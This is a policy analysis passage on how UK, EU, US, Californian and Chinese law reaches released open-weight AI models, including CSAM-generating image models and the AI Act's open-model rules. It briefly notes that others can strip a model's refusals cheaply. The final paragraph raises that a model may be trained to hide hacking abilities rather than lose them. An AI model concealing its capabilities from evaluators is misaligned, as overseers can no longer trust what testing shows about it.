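American platforms must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they become aware of it, although federal law doesn't require them to search for it. These reports can expose someone who uses a local model. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors allege that a Wisconsin man used an open-weight image model to make thousands of sexual images of children and sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram reported the account, and the police then searched his devices.

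### Which laws reach a released model

Developers can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, but they have trouble enforcing the terms. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A developer has to discover a breach before it can sue, and someone who plans to commit a serious crime is unlikely to worry about a licence.

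Public law has more force, but most of it applies to one stage in a model's life.

| Law | Whom it binds | How a breach could come to light without logs |
|---|---|---|
| UK offence concerning CSAM image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Searches of devices, investigations of forums, public listings |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM | Those who supply AI systems or use them professionally | Tests of the service from outside, complaints from victims |
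| EU duties for general-purpose models | Mainly the original developer | Missing documents, official tests of the model |
| US federal law on abuse images and intimate imagery | People who make or share the images, and platforms that host them | Reports from platforms and victims, searches of devices |
| California's law on frontier models | Large developers | Missing documents, whistleblowers |

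The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating CSAM. Unusually, the offence covers the model as well as its output, so police who find a custom model on a seized computer don't have to prove that it ever produced a picture. It does not cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it. Police would still need some reason to suspect the owner of a private copy.

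The offence doesn't apply to text models that have lost their refusals. British law already prohibits making sexual images of adults without their consent. Transformer reported in June 2026 that Parliament had also passed a ban on distributing tools for making such images, but that the government had not yet implemented it.

**European Union.** Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is too recent to show how regulators will enforce it. Regulators should be able to detect many breaches without logs by testing public services, much as AI Forensics did.

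The ban is less suited to released weights. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A website that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but a file of weights on a sharing site may not be. The Act's duties for users of AI systems also exclude personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes sexual images of a colleague on his own computer would therefore fall under national criminal law instead.

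Sharing sites have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. They must give people a way to report illegal content, and may become liable if they know about it and don't act promptly. The EU can't impose a general duty to monitor what users upload, so removal often depends on a victim or researcher finding the file and reporting it.

The AI Act treats open models more leniently than closed ones unless they are very powerful. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open licence is exempt from some documentation duties, though it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not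 they publish the weights.

Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply, recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. A regulator can check this work without logs by reading the documents and downloading the weights.

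The people who alter the model mostly escape these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. The EU can therefore require a developer to consider how others might alter its model, but it has little control over the thousands of altered versions that follow.

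**United States.** Federal law restricts the images people make far more than the models they use. It prohibits AI-generated CSAM that looks real or depicts an identifiable child. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Transformer, the US has not explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making them. Hassan's letter to Hugging Face cited the company's own policies and didn't accuse it of breaking any law.

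The Constitution may also protect some private conduct. In *Anderegg*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the defendant could not be prosecuted merely for possessing obscene images at home if they showed no real child. The charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the ruling on possession.

When Özcan and colleagues reviewed US federal law in July 2025, nothing in it stopped a developer from publishing a capable model. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting, leaving only voluntary guidance. States have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. It applies to both open-weight and closed models, but it doesn't forbid publishing weights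 or bind a person who later removes a model's refusals. The reporting requirement also misses incidents that the developer never learns about.

**China.** Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, China's rules could affect users in other countries more than their own governments' rules do. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models judged "world-leading".

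Developers began to change their releases before the ban took effect. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched the latest version of Qwen without publishing its weights. Reducing a model's hacking abilities will prevent misuse after release only if the developers removed those abilities and didn't just train the model to hide them. Withholding the weights is more reliable, and it is also the easiest of these measures to enforce without logs, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights.
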